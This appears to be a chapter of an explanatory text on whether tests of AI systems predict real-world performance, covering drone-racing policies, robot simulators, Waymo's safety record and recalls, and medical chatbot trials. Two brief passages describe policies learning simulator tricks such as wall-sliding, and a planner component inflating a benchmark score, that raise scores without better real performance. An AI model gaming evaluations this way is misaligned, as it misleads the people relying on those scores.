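Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, took almost the opposite approach with a racing drone called Swift. They wanted it to fly one track extremely fast, so they made the simulator accurate for that track, which had seven square gates and a 75-metre lap.

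Swift's policy was first trained in an ordinary simulator for about 50 minutes on one workstation. The researchers then flew the drone around the real track for about 50 seconds in total while external cameras recorded its exact position. They used the recordings to measure how far the drone's sensor-based position estimates were from its true position, and how far its actual acceleration was from the simulator's prediction. They fitted a statistical model to each error, added both models to the simulator, and trained the policy further. The model of position errors generated random errors similar to the real ones, so the policy learned to fly with inaccurate position estimates.

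In more realistic simulations, policies without this correction could not complete a lap, even when trained with domain randomization. Randomization may still help drones, since its success depends on what developers vary and by how much.

Swift then raced three human champions, who had practised on the track for a week:

| Opponent | Races | Won by Swift |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover | 9 | 5 |
| Thomas Bitmatta | 7 | 4 |
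| Marvin Schaepper | 9 | 6 |
| Total | 25 | 15 |

Swift also set the fastest race time, half a second ahead of the best human. With only 25 races, its true chance of winning could be from about 41% to 77%, so the results show it was at the champions' level but don't clearly show it was better. Of its ten losses, four came from collisions with the opponent, four from hitting a gate and two from being slower. The policy received no information about its opponent, so it could not slow down to protect a lead or take more risk when behind.

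Swift raced in a narrow range of conditions. Its vision system relied on the surroundings looking as they had in training, and Kaufmann and colleagues warn that it can fail if the lighting changes. Human pilots cope with such changes and can often fly on after a crash, which Swift had not learned to do. Swift also needed external cameras at the track to collect its correction data. The result is strong evidence that training in simulation can produce champion-level flying, but it tells us little about how well Swift would fly elsewhere.

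A competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 removed some of these advantages. The organisers supplied the drones, designed the track, and banned external tracking and precise measurement of the course. The winning drone, entered by Delft University of Technology, used one camera and a motion sensor. Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026) report in *MonoRace* that it beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament and reached 100 km/h. Its best time for two laps was 16.56 seconds, compared with 19.14 for the fastest human in the tournament. None of its three human opponents finished their race against it, and the drone didn't finish the final either.

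The Delft team trained several networks with domain randomization, some faster and some safer, and ran 100 simulated flights with each. The average simulated times closely matched the real ones. The simulated crash rates predicted real crash rates less well, because the simulator did not accurately reproduce the drone's errors in estimating its position from camera images. The safest network completed 38 of 43 real flights.

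The same system came only third in a race among four AI drones, because it had no way to avoid collisions. Performance also varied between teams. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) describes another team that won podium places at the event with a top speed of 43.2 km/h in the main time trial. One victory therefore does not show how well autonomous drones fly in general.

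End-to-end policies have since made progress in drones too. The policy in *SkyDreamer* (2025) produces motor commands directly from vision and flies manoeuvres such as an inverted loop on a real drone. Its input is a simplified picture marking the gates, not the raw camera image. This supports Gervet and colleagues' explanation of what went wrong in the homes, because a simulator can reproduce such a picture much more faithfully than it can reproduce a camera image.

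Some robots that learned to walk in simulation also walk well in the real world. Aljalbout and colleagues attribute four-legged robots' ability to cross difficult ground, and more recent progress in controlling two-legged robots, to simulators that run thousands of robots in parallel. Humanoid robots also have to handle objects, and simulators' simplified contact physics causes particular trouble for that. A humanoid's ability to walk over rubble after training in simulation is therefore little evidence that it could load a dishwasher.

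### Whether simulated scores predict real ones

A simulator can be useful for comparing policies even if its predicted success rates are inaccurate. Kadian and colleagues tested this by arranging cardboard obstacles in a room in three ways and scanning each arrangement into the Habitat simulator. They ran nine navigation policies on the same routes in the room and in simulation, with 405 runs in each. The real runs took 40.5 hours and the simulated ones took less than a minute.

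They measured agreement with the Pearson correlation. If xᵢ is policy i's success rate in simulation, yᵢ is its real success rate, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all policies, then

correlation = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²].

The correlation between policies' success rates in simulation and in reality is 1 if the two rates, plotted against each other, lie on a rising straight line, and near 0 if they have no linear relationship. With settings close to those of a public competition held in 2019, the correlation was 0.18. Almost every policy had a near-perfect score in simulation, while real success rates varied widely.

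Kadian and colleagues then tested the simulator with and without letting the robot slide along walls, and with eleven levels of random error in its movements. The best combination of settings raised the correlation to 0.844. On a score that also rewards short routes, the simulator ranked five of the 36 pairs of policies in the wrong order, down from nine.

Turning off the sliding removed a known error, so some of the improvement is probably real. But the researchers used the same nine policies in the same room both to choose the settings and to measure the result. With only nine policies, a correlation of 0.844 is also compatible with a true value between about 0.4 and 0.97, even before allowing for the choice of settings.

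Simulated success rates can also correlate highly with real ones while being far too high or too low. If three policies succeed 20%, 30% and 40% of the time in simulation and 60%, 70% and 80% in reality, the correlation is 1, although every prediction is 40 percentage points too low. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) also uses mean maximum rank violation. When simulation ranks two policies in the wrong order, the violation is the difference between their real success rates. The measure averages each policy's largest violation. Reversing policies with real success rates of 50% and 52% gives a violation of 0.02, while reversing policies at 20% and 80% gives 0.60.

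Recent studies of robots that handle objects report much closer agreement between simulation and reality than Kadian's team found at first. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) finds a correlation of 0.96 between simulated success at picking up objects and results on 752 real tasks, and a correlation of 0.98 between the two rankings. The correlations for opening and closing things are also positive, but they come from fewer real attempts and are less certain. *WorldComposer* (2026) finds a correlation of 0.91 for four policies on three tasks. It tested each policy at several levels of difficulty, so part of that figure may reflect agreement about which conditions are hard rather than which policy is better.

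Some developers now replace the hand-written physics with a world model, a neural network that predicts what will happen after each of the robot's actions. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) uses a video model to predict what the robot's cameras would show. The model ranked eight versions of a policy accurately but predicted lower success rates than they achieved on real robots.

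*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) describes a world model that learns from failures as well as successes. Its predicted success rates differed from the real ones by an average of 2.41 percentage points over 90 matched sessions. That is close, but a new set of sessions could easily give a larger difference, because the measured success rate of a policy that succeeded in half of 90 real sessions would have a margin of error of about 10 points.

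Soft objects such as ropes and stuffed toys are difficult to model in ordinary simulators. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) tests a simulator designed for such objects by comparing policies' simulated and real success rates at different stages of training. For one policy that packed a toy, both rates peaked after 5,000 training steps and had fallen sharply by 7,000, so a developer using the simulator to decide when to stop training would have chosen the right point. For other policies, the simulated and real rates differed but rose and fell together. With 16 to 27 attempts at each stage, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of roughly 19 to 25 percentage points, so some of those differences may be due to chance.

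As with the image classifiers retrained on ImageNot, rankings and trends carried over better than absolute performance. A developer can reasonably use such a simulator to choose which policies to try on a real robot, but still has to test the real robot to find out how often it will fail, for example by dropping a glass.

### Realistic simulators and validated ones

Kadian and colleagues argue that people should judge a simulator mainly by how well it predicts real results, not by how realistic it looks. In their experiment, the Habitat simulator predicted real results best when the simulated robot moved exactly as commanded, although real robots never do. Adding random error to the movements made the predictions worse, probably because the available model of the error didn't match their robot. Similarly, Gervet and colleagues found that training a policy with simulated depth-camera noise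 made it perform worse in a real home.

Realism sometimes matters a great deal. When Kadian's team removed 5% of the triangles that made up the scanned surfaces, the correlation between simulated and real results dropped by 23%. Developers can't easily tell in advance which details matter, so they have to compare simulated results with real ones.

A comparison of simulated and real results has to cover the quantity that someone wants to predict. The Delft team's simulator predicted lap times well but crashes poorly. A racing team could use it to choose the fastest network, but a company that wanted to fly drones near people would care most about crashes.

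A simulator can also be good for training but bad for testing. OpenAI did not closely match its simulated Rubik's cube to a real one, and most of its simulated worlds had the wrong gravity, but the policy trained in them could handle a real cube. The simulated scores on the block task were still misleading. A successful robot therefore shows that its simulator was good enough for training, but not that the simulator can be trusted to evaluate the next robot.

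Training policies in a simulator can also make it a less reliable test. A simulator might correctly rank policies trained elsewhere, because none of them had a chance to learn to exploit its errors. Once developers start training policies in it, some will learn tricks such as sliding along walls, which raise their scores without improving their performance in the real world. Developers would then need to run new tests on real robots, preferably with policies and rooms they had not used to adjust the simulator.

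Tests on real robots are expensive, which is why people want simulators. *RobotArena ∞* (2025), a benchmark that turns videos of real robots into simulated scenes, is meant to replace real-world evaluation. The paper compares simulated and real results on a single task, putting a carrot on a plate, with three policies. Two succeeded in both settings and one failed in both. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about other tasks or about policies of similar ability, which developers most need help comparing.

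Validation is even harder when the robot works among people. Aljalbout and colleagues note that simulators usually give people preset movements and basic reactions, whereas real people's behavior is complicated and often irrational. This problem is unavoidable for a self-driving car but mostly absent for a robot that looks for a couch in an empty house.

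## Self-driving cars, from simulation to public roads

Self-driving cars are among the few AI systems with a long public record of both testing and open deployment. Google's cars covered about 1.3 million miles on public roads between 2009 and 2015, with trained operators ready to take over. By June 2026, Waymo, which grew out of that project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver.

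### What forecasters expected

In August 2016 Ford announced that it would have a fully autonomous car, without a steering wheel or pedals, in commercial ride-hailing service by 2021. It never launched one, and Argo AI, the company developing the driving software, closed in 2022. In September 2016 John Zimmer, a co-founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that self-driving cars would provide most of Lyft's rides within five years. In 2021 people still drove nearly all of them, and Lyft sold its self-driving division. The forecast that Mitchell quotes, of ten million self-driving cars by 2020, was even less accurate if it meant cars that need no driver. Waymo's fleet in November 2026 was 4,488 vehicles.

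These forecasts were wrong about speed and scale, but the technology did arrive. Waymo now operates in 15 American cities, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). The missed deadlines of 2020 and 2021 did not mean that driverless taxis were impossible.

The forecasters had little evidence about safety. Google's cars had 11 crashes in 1.3 million miles, two of which involved injuries and none a death. A comparison with human drivers published in early 2016 was inconclusive about injuries and deaths because the cars had not driven far enough.

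### Why rare failures are hard to measure

Suppose that every mile carries the same small chance p of a death, independently of all the others. The chance of driving n miles without a death is then (1 − p)ⁿ. After n miles without one, the 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance equal to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p.

If a car drives n miles without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n per mile, a result statisticians call the rule of three. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show that a car's death rate is below that, its developer needs about 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or 275 million, miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

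This calculation comes from Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, published in 2016. It assumes that nothing goes wrong. By the same method, one death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock also worked out how far cars would have to drive to support more precise claims:

| What the developer wants to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
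|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% of its true value | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% below the human rate (80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving before release could not show that self-driving cars were safe, at least as measured by deaths and injuries. Waymo's cars have since driven hundreds of millions of miles, but mostly as part of a taxi service. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warned that it might be impossible to measure safety accurately until a great many of the cars were on the road.

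Strigini (2025) points out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that the arithmetic also assumes that the car and its use stay the same. Developers change the software every few weeks or months and add new roads and cities. Miles driven with last year's software are evidence about this year's only if the changes did not make the car less safe. If a thousand cars run the same software, one error can affect many of them on the same day, so their miles are not independent trials.

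### Scoring planners on recorded and interactive driving

Simulators can supply extra test miles cheaply, but the results depend on what the simulated test measures. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways of testing a planner, the part of the software that decides where the car goes next. Both use nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of real driving, and both give the planner perfect information about the vehicles around it.

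In the first test, called open-loop, the simulator replays a recording. The planner proposes a path for the next eight seconds and scores well if it matches what the human driver did. The car follows the recording whatever the planner proposes. In the second, called closed-loop, the planner controls the car for 15 seconds, and its score falls sharply if it causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to make progress. Both scores run from 0 to 100, and in the closed-loop results below the other vehicles react to the car:

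| Planner | Type | Recorded driving (open-loop) | Interactive driving (closed-loop) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | Learned | 86 | 54 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 83 | 55 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 50 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 64 | 72 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 42 | 92 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | Rules | 38 | 77 |

Across these six planners, the correlation between the two scores is −0.92. A developer who chose the planner with the best score on recorded driving would have picked one of the worst at driving.

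The Intelligent Driver Model is more than twenty years old. It follows the middle of a lane and sets its acceleration by

acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²],

where v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead and s\* the safe gap. The constants a and δ set how strongly it accelerates. On a clear road it speeds up until it reaches v₀, and it brakes when the gap shrinks to s\*. The model sometimes picks a different lane from the human driver, which ruins its open-loop score even if it drives safely.

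PDM-Open predicted human drivers' paths better than far more elaborate planners, even though it receives only the centerline of its route and the car's own recent movements, with no information about other vehicles. In that open-loop test, each prediction starts from the car's recorded position, so errors don't build up. When PDM-Open controls the car, its small errors add up until the car may leave the road.

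Dauner and colleagues won the 2023 nuPlan competition, which counted both open-loop and closed-loop scores, by combining rule-based and learned planning. In the version they describe, rules choose the first two seconds of the path and a learned component adjusts the rest. The simulated car's controller uses only the first two seconds, so the learned component raised the open-loop score from 42 to 84 without changing how the car drove.

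Interactive simulation also has faults. In simulated traffic that reacts, human drivers' recorded paths scored 80 and PDM-Closed scored 92. PDM-Closed chooses its path using a scoring rule much like the benchmark's, so its higher score is weak evidence that it drives better than people. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), a later paper on the nuPlan benchmark, adds that the simulated traffic follows a rule similar to the Intelligent Driver Model, which may favour that model. But this can't explain most of the model's lead, because the model scored 76 even when the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements.

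### Waymo's road record

Waymo publishes a comparison between its driverless cars and human drivers in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The figures up to June 2026 count crashes regardless of who was at fault:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
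| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

The human benchmark uses police-reported crashes and estimates of miles driven in the same areas. It covers passenger vehicles and excludes freeways. Waymo's analysts weight each part of a city by how much Waymo drives there, since human crash rates are higher in dense districts. This is the same kind of reweighting as in the transport formula, applied to human drivers.

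The analysts also raise the human rate for crashes with any injury, because an estimated 32% of them are not reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles and the reduction about 74%. The airbag figures are not adjusted this way and show reductions of at least 82%, so the overall conclusion does not depend on the adjustment.

Serious crashes are so rare that the sample is small despite the mileage. The published figures imply that Waymo had about three, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, though even 85% would be a very large improvement.

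Waymo groups deaths with serious injuries because, it says, it has driven too few miles for a statistically meaningful comparison of deaths alone. Its 271 million miles are close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but that standard applies only if nobody died, and the published totals don't show whether anyone did.

Waymo researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and put the company's software in the place of each driver in turn. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about familiar causes of death, such as speeding. But the sample contains only crashes that human drivers had, so it can't reveal fatal mistakes that only a machine would make.

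Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, cites a study of insurance claims led by the reinsurer Swiss Re in collaboration with Waymo. It also found that Waymo's cars did better than human drivers. Over 25.3 million miles, the cars had nine property-damage claims and two injury claims, reductions of 88% and 92% compared with human drivers in the same regions. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, made its own estimate in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. It counted 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million driverless miles.

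*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage estimates. Its results agree with the earlier finding that Waymo's largest reductions are in crashes at intersections. The method can't measure overall crash rates, but an error in counting miles is unlikely to explain this agreement.

### Failures that appeared in service

Some of the most serious faults in Waymo's cars were discovered only after deployment. One arose from a software update dated 20 August 2025. Waymo's cars are designed not to obstruct buses, and for a long time this caused no trouble around school buses. The update changed how the software predicted other vehicles' intentions, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) from NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator. Some cars then stopped for a school bus, wrongly calculated that they were in its way, and drove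 on while its red lights were still flashing.

Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles in November 2025. By then, police had issued 12 citations, and no collision had occurred. But on 12 January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin and sent a remote employee the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the employee answered "No" and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that NHTSA began examining in November 2026 whether the update had worked, since most of the known violations came after it.

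A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 exposed a weakness in how Waymo's fleet relies on remote staff. The cut affected nearly a third of the city and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote employee for confirmation. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), so many cars asked for confirmation at once that responses were slow. Cars stopped in the road and held up traffic.

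A queue like this can fail suddenly once requests arrive faster than remote staff can answer them. Staff who can answer 100 requests a minute keep up with 90, but if 150 arrive each minute, the backlog reaches 1,000 after 20 minutes. A test of one car at one dark signal would not have revealed this problem. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, adds that some of the stalled cars were blocking one another, so freeing one could require moving another first. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that regulators should now demand proof that such fleets can handle an earthquake.

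In April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and drove into it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles. Waymo's interim remedy was to keep its cars away from such roads when flooding was likely, while it worked on a permanent remedy.

The cars had their most persistent trouble on freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in April in which cars in Phoenix drove past closure signs into construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into active construction lanes. Waymo suspended freeway driving, changed the software and resumed on 25 June.

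The new software did not solve the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. In another case, a car tried to overtake police who were deliberately slowing the traffic. California banned Waymo from its freeways from 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide. Freeways had been open to its cars in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Waymo recalled all 4,488 vehicles and was still working on a remedy at the end of November.

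Waymo reports no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents in the autumn, so the ban is consistent with the company's low injury rate, especially since the published comparison leaves out freeways. A count of injury crashes also leaves out cars illegally passing school buses or blocking streets, unless somebody gets hurt. The count can measure past harm well but still give little warning of a fault that has not yet hurt anyone.

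The same caution applies to judging the cars by individual crashes. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Federal investigators are examining whether the car drove carefully enough. Their finding matters for that situation, but it will not change the broader comparison. Waymo's cars had seven crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with the 93 expected from the human benchmark.

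### New cities and new weather

Waymo's rate of crashes with any injury varies much less between cities than the human rate does. It ranges from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The percentage reduction relative to the human benchmark therefore depends partly on how often local drivers crash. It is 90% in San Francisco and 71% in Phoenix, although Waymo's rate is slightly lower in Phoenix.

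This is good evidence that Waymo would injure fewer people than human drivers do in a new city with similar streets and weather. Even if human drivers there were as safe as those in Phoenix, Waymo's average rate of 0.67 would have to nearly triple to match theirs. The size of the improvement is much harder to predict.

Insurers need such a prediction to set a price. Jang's method, which comes from insurance mathematics, estimates a city's crash rate roughly as

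Z × (the city's own rate) + (1 − Z) × (the average across cities),

where Z rises from 0 towards 1 as the city's own record grows. In four cities with 116 million miles between them, Z was only 0.12 to 0.46, so even there the average carried more weight than local experience. In a new city Z starts at zero. Jang also tried to give more weight to cities with similar roads and traffic, but calculates that it would take about twelve cities to detect any benefit from this. Four cities are too few to establish which similarities matter.

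The amount of local driving needed to assess safety depends on the outcome being measured. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash to show that its rate was below the average human benchmark of 0.21 per million miles. Waymo has had no such crash in 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, which its table lists as a 100% reduction. But human drivers would be expected to have only about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, and a fleet no safer than them would have a 15% chance of having none.

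Waymo's record doesn't show how well its cars would drive in snow. Waymo says that the cities in its data have no appreciable snowfall, so neither its own figures nor the human benchmark includes driving in it. The transport formula can't fill this gap by reweighting dry-road miles. Waymo enters new areas in stages, starting with closed-course trials and moving to phased testing on public roads. In a city with hard winters, those stages would need to include winter.

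Waymo's safety figures also depend on its remote staff and its decisions about where and when the cars may drive, not only on its software. The company can keep its cars off a road that is likely to flood, while the human benchmark includes people who drive there anyway. A regulator in a new city would have to ask whether the same staffing and restrictions will apply, and what the cars will do if a storm or a power cut affects the whole fleet at once.

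## Medical advice: exam questions, simulated patients and real people

Waymo's safety record depends partly on its remote staff, and a medical chatbot depends even more on people, because its advice is useful only if somebody describes the right symptoms and acts on the answer. Large language models (LLMs) now get nearly perfect scores on medical licensing exams, and some health services are considering them as a first point of contact for patients. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the models' medical knowledge helps people who have no medical training.

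### A randomised study with the public

Between August and October 2024, the researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom and randomly assigned them to four groups. One group used the chatbot GPT-4o, one used Llama 3, and one used Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each person worked through up to two of ten medical scenarios, giving 600 answers per group.

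Each scenario described someone's symptoms, daily life and medical history, including details irrelevant to the problem. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named every condition they thought relevant. Three doctors had revised the scenarios until they all agreed on the right level of care. Four others had listed the possible conditions, and an answer counted as correct if it named at least one condition on their combined list.

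The researchers also gave the scenarios and questions directly to the models:

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using these models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the chatbot users did, but was significantly better at naming relevant conditions, with odds 1.76 times as high. If the chatbot users named a relevant condition a third of the time, the control group would have done so about 47% of the time.

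Some of the gap between models and people may come from the scoring. A longer list of conditions is more likely to include a correct one, and people listed only 1.33 on average. Everyone gave a single answer to the question about care, so list length couldn't affect the scores, and the gap was much smaller, at about 13 percentage points.

### Where the information was lost

Bean and colleagues counted how often the chatbot mentioned a relevant condition in the conversations. GPT-4o did so in 65.7% of cases, Llama 3 in 67.0% and Command R+ in 73.2%. On average, the models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when given the full scenario and 69% in conversation, while people named one in under 34.5% of their final answers.

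To explain the first drop, the researchers read 30 transcripts. In 16 of them, the person's first message left out necessary information, and only seven of those people mentioned further symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. In two cases, a model gave a correct suggestion and then added wrong ones after the user supplied more detail. In two others, it focused on a single unimportant term, such as "Saudi Arabia". In the most serious case, two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

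The second drop was larger. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions people then listed, 38.7% were correct, little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. In Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, Adam Mahdi, who ran the study, says AI has the medical knowledge but people struggle to get useful advice from it. That is a fair summary, but the users' task was hard because about two-thirds of the suggestions were wrong.

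Laypeople may also be unable to tell good answers from poor ones. In *Faithful or Just Plausible* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated three chatbots' answers to patient-style questions. The physicians rated some chatbots clearly higher than others, while the laypeople rated all three favourably. The sample is very small, but the result fits the transcripts.

Bean's participants were also only imagining their symptoms. A person in real pain might describe it more fully or be too frightened to describe it well, so the study doesn't establish how often chatbots help people who are ill.

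### Exams and simulated patients as substitutes

A study with 1,298 people is slow and expensive, so developers would prefer a test that needs no human participants. Bean and colleagues checked whether two common tests of this kind would have predicted their results.

The first test used 236 questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams, that mentioned conditions from the ten scenarios. The models mostly scored above the human pass mark of about 60%. For every combination of model and scenario, the model's exam score was higher than its users' success rate at naming conditions. In several cases the model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%. Exam scores were also largely uncorrelated with users' results, so they could not be used to predict which scenarios would cause the most trouble.

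For the second test, GPT-4o played the patient. It received a scenario, consulted one of the three chatbots in everyday language and then answered the same two questions. Across 300 conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time. The result for conditions is closer to people's than the models' own scores were, but both figures are still much higher than people's. The simulated patients also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right level of care either every time or never.

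The researchers then fitted lines to see whether scenarios that were easy for simulated patients were also easy for people. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated patients scored 10 points higher on a scenario, people also scored 10 points higher, on average. The slopes for the level of care were between 0.20 and 0.33. Those for naming conditions were between −0.17 and −0.01, which amounts to no relationship. Each line was fitted to only ten scenarios, so the slopes are imprecise, but even the upper ends of their confidence intervals are well below 1.

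*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) later measured how simulated users differ from people on τ-bench, the benchmark of customer-service conversations. In 165 tasks, 451 people played the customers, and then 31 language models played the same customers. GPT-5.2 was the agent throughout, and it succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

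The simulated customers were easier to serve. They tended to give their name, email address and order number at once, where a person might write only that they need help with a return. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1.0% of its messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's. Zhou and colleagues scored each such habit by

similarity = 100 × 2 × min(m, h) / (m + h),

where m is the simulator's rate and h is the human rate. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3%, which gives a similarity of about 48 out of 100. The researchers combined many such scores with measures of task success and user ratings in a single index. The best simulator reached 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating people. Instructions based on the study's findings made one simulator more human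 in some respects, but lowered its overall score from 70.9 to 64.6.

The people playing the customers also disagreed with the benchmark's automatic grader. They judged that 70.6% of the conversations it failed were successful, and that 33% of those it passed were unsuccessful or only partly successful.

Zhou and colleagues warn that their figures may not apply to medicine. But Bean's study found the same kind of inflation in medical advice, with an older agent and a different simulator.

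Some developers check whether a simulated patient is believable. For *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), two senior physicians reviewed 32 conversations with a simulator based on real general-practice records and found its messages consistent with the records and clinically plausible. This kind of review can catch obvious errors, but it can't show that an AI system would succeed as often with real patients. A simulator could write only plausible messages and still leave out symptoms far less often than patients do. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the conclusions hold.

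### GPT-4o in Kenyan clinics

GPT-4o, which had not helped the British participants, did better in Nairobi, where clinicians at Penda Health, a network of clinics, used it through software designed around their work. Most of them are clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a one-year internship. The software, AI Consult, runs in the background and has GPT-4o review the patient's record each time a clinician finishes a section. A green mark means no concerns and a yellow one means advice is available. A red alert interrupts the clinician, who must acknowledge it but may ignore the advice.

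Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits to 15 clinics after Penda had randomly given half of its clinicians access. Independent physicians rated the notes from 5,666 of the visits without knowing which clinicians had the program. They found fewer errors in the group that used it:

| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction after Penda promoted its use |
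|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 17% | 32% |
| Choosing tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

In the later period, the program prevented about one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. Going by the published figures, about 49% of visits still had a treatment error, down from about 57%.

The model was the same in both periods, but clinicians used it differently. At first, those with access left a red alert unresolved in 35–40% of visits, no better than the comparison group, whose clinicians could not see the alerts the program recorded. Penda then coached the clinicians with access and showed them how they compared with colleagues. Their rate fell to 20%, while the comparison group's stayed at about 40%. Staff who watched clinicians at work had also found that the program slowed down when many people used it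 at once, a fault that earlier testing had missed. Engineers brought the average response time below three seconds.

Clinicians had to press a button to ask an earlier version for advice, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. Penda chose GPT-4o partly for its speed, because it was hard for clinicians to act on advice that arrived after they had explained the treatment to the patient.

The error ratings are limited because physicians judged the written notes, not the visits. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more, so some of the improvement, especially in history-taking, may come from fuller notes rather than better care. Physicians who rated the same visit also often disagreed about whether it contained an error. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

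### Whether patients recovered

In follow-up calls about a week after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients did not respond.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) later measured patients' health on a larger scale. The study randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. Its main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care or being harmed by a missed diagnosis.

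Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult. The 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not show that the program helped patients recover.

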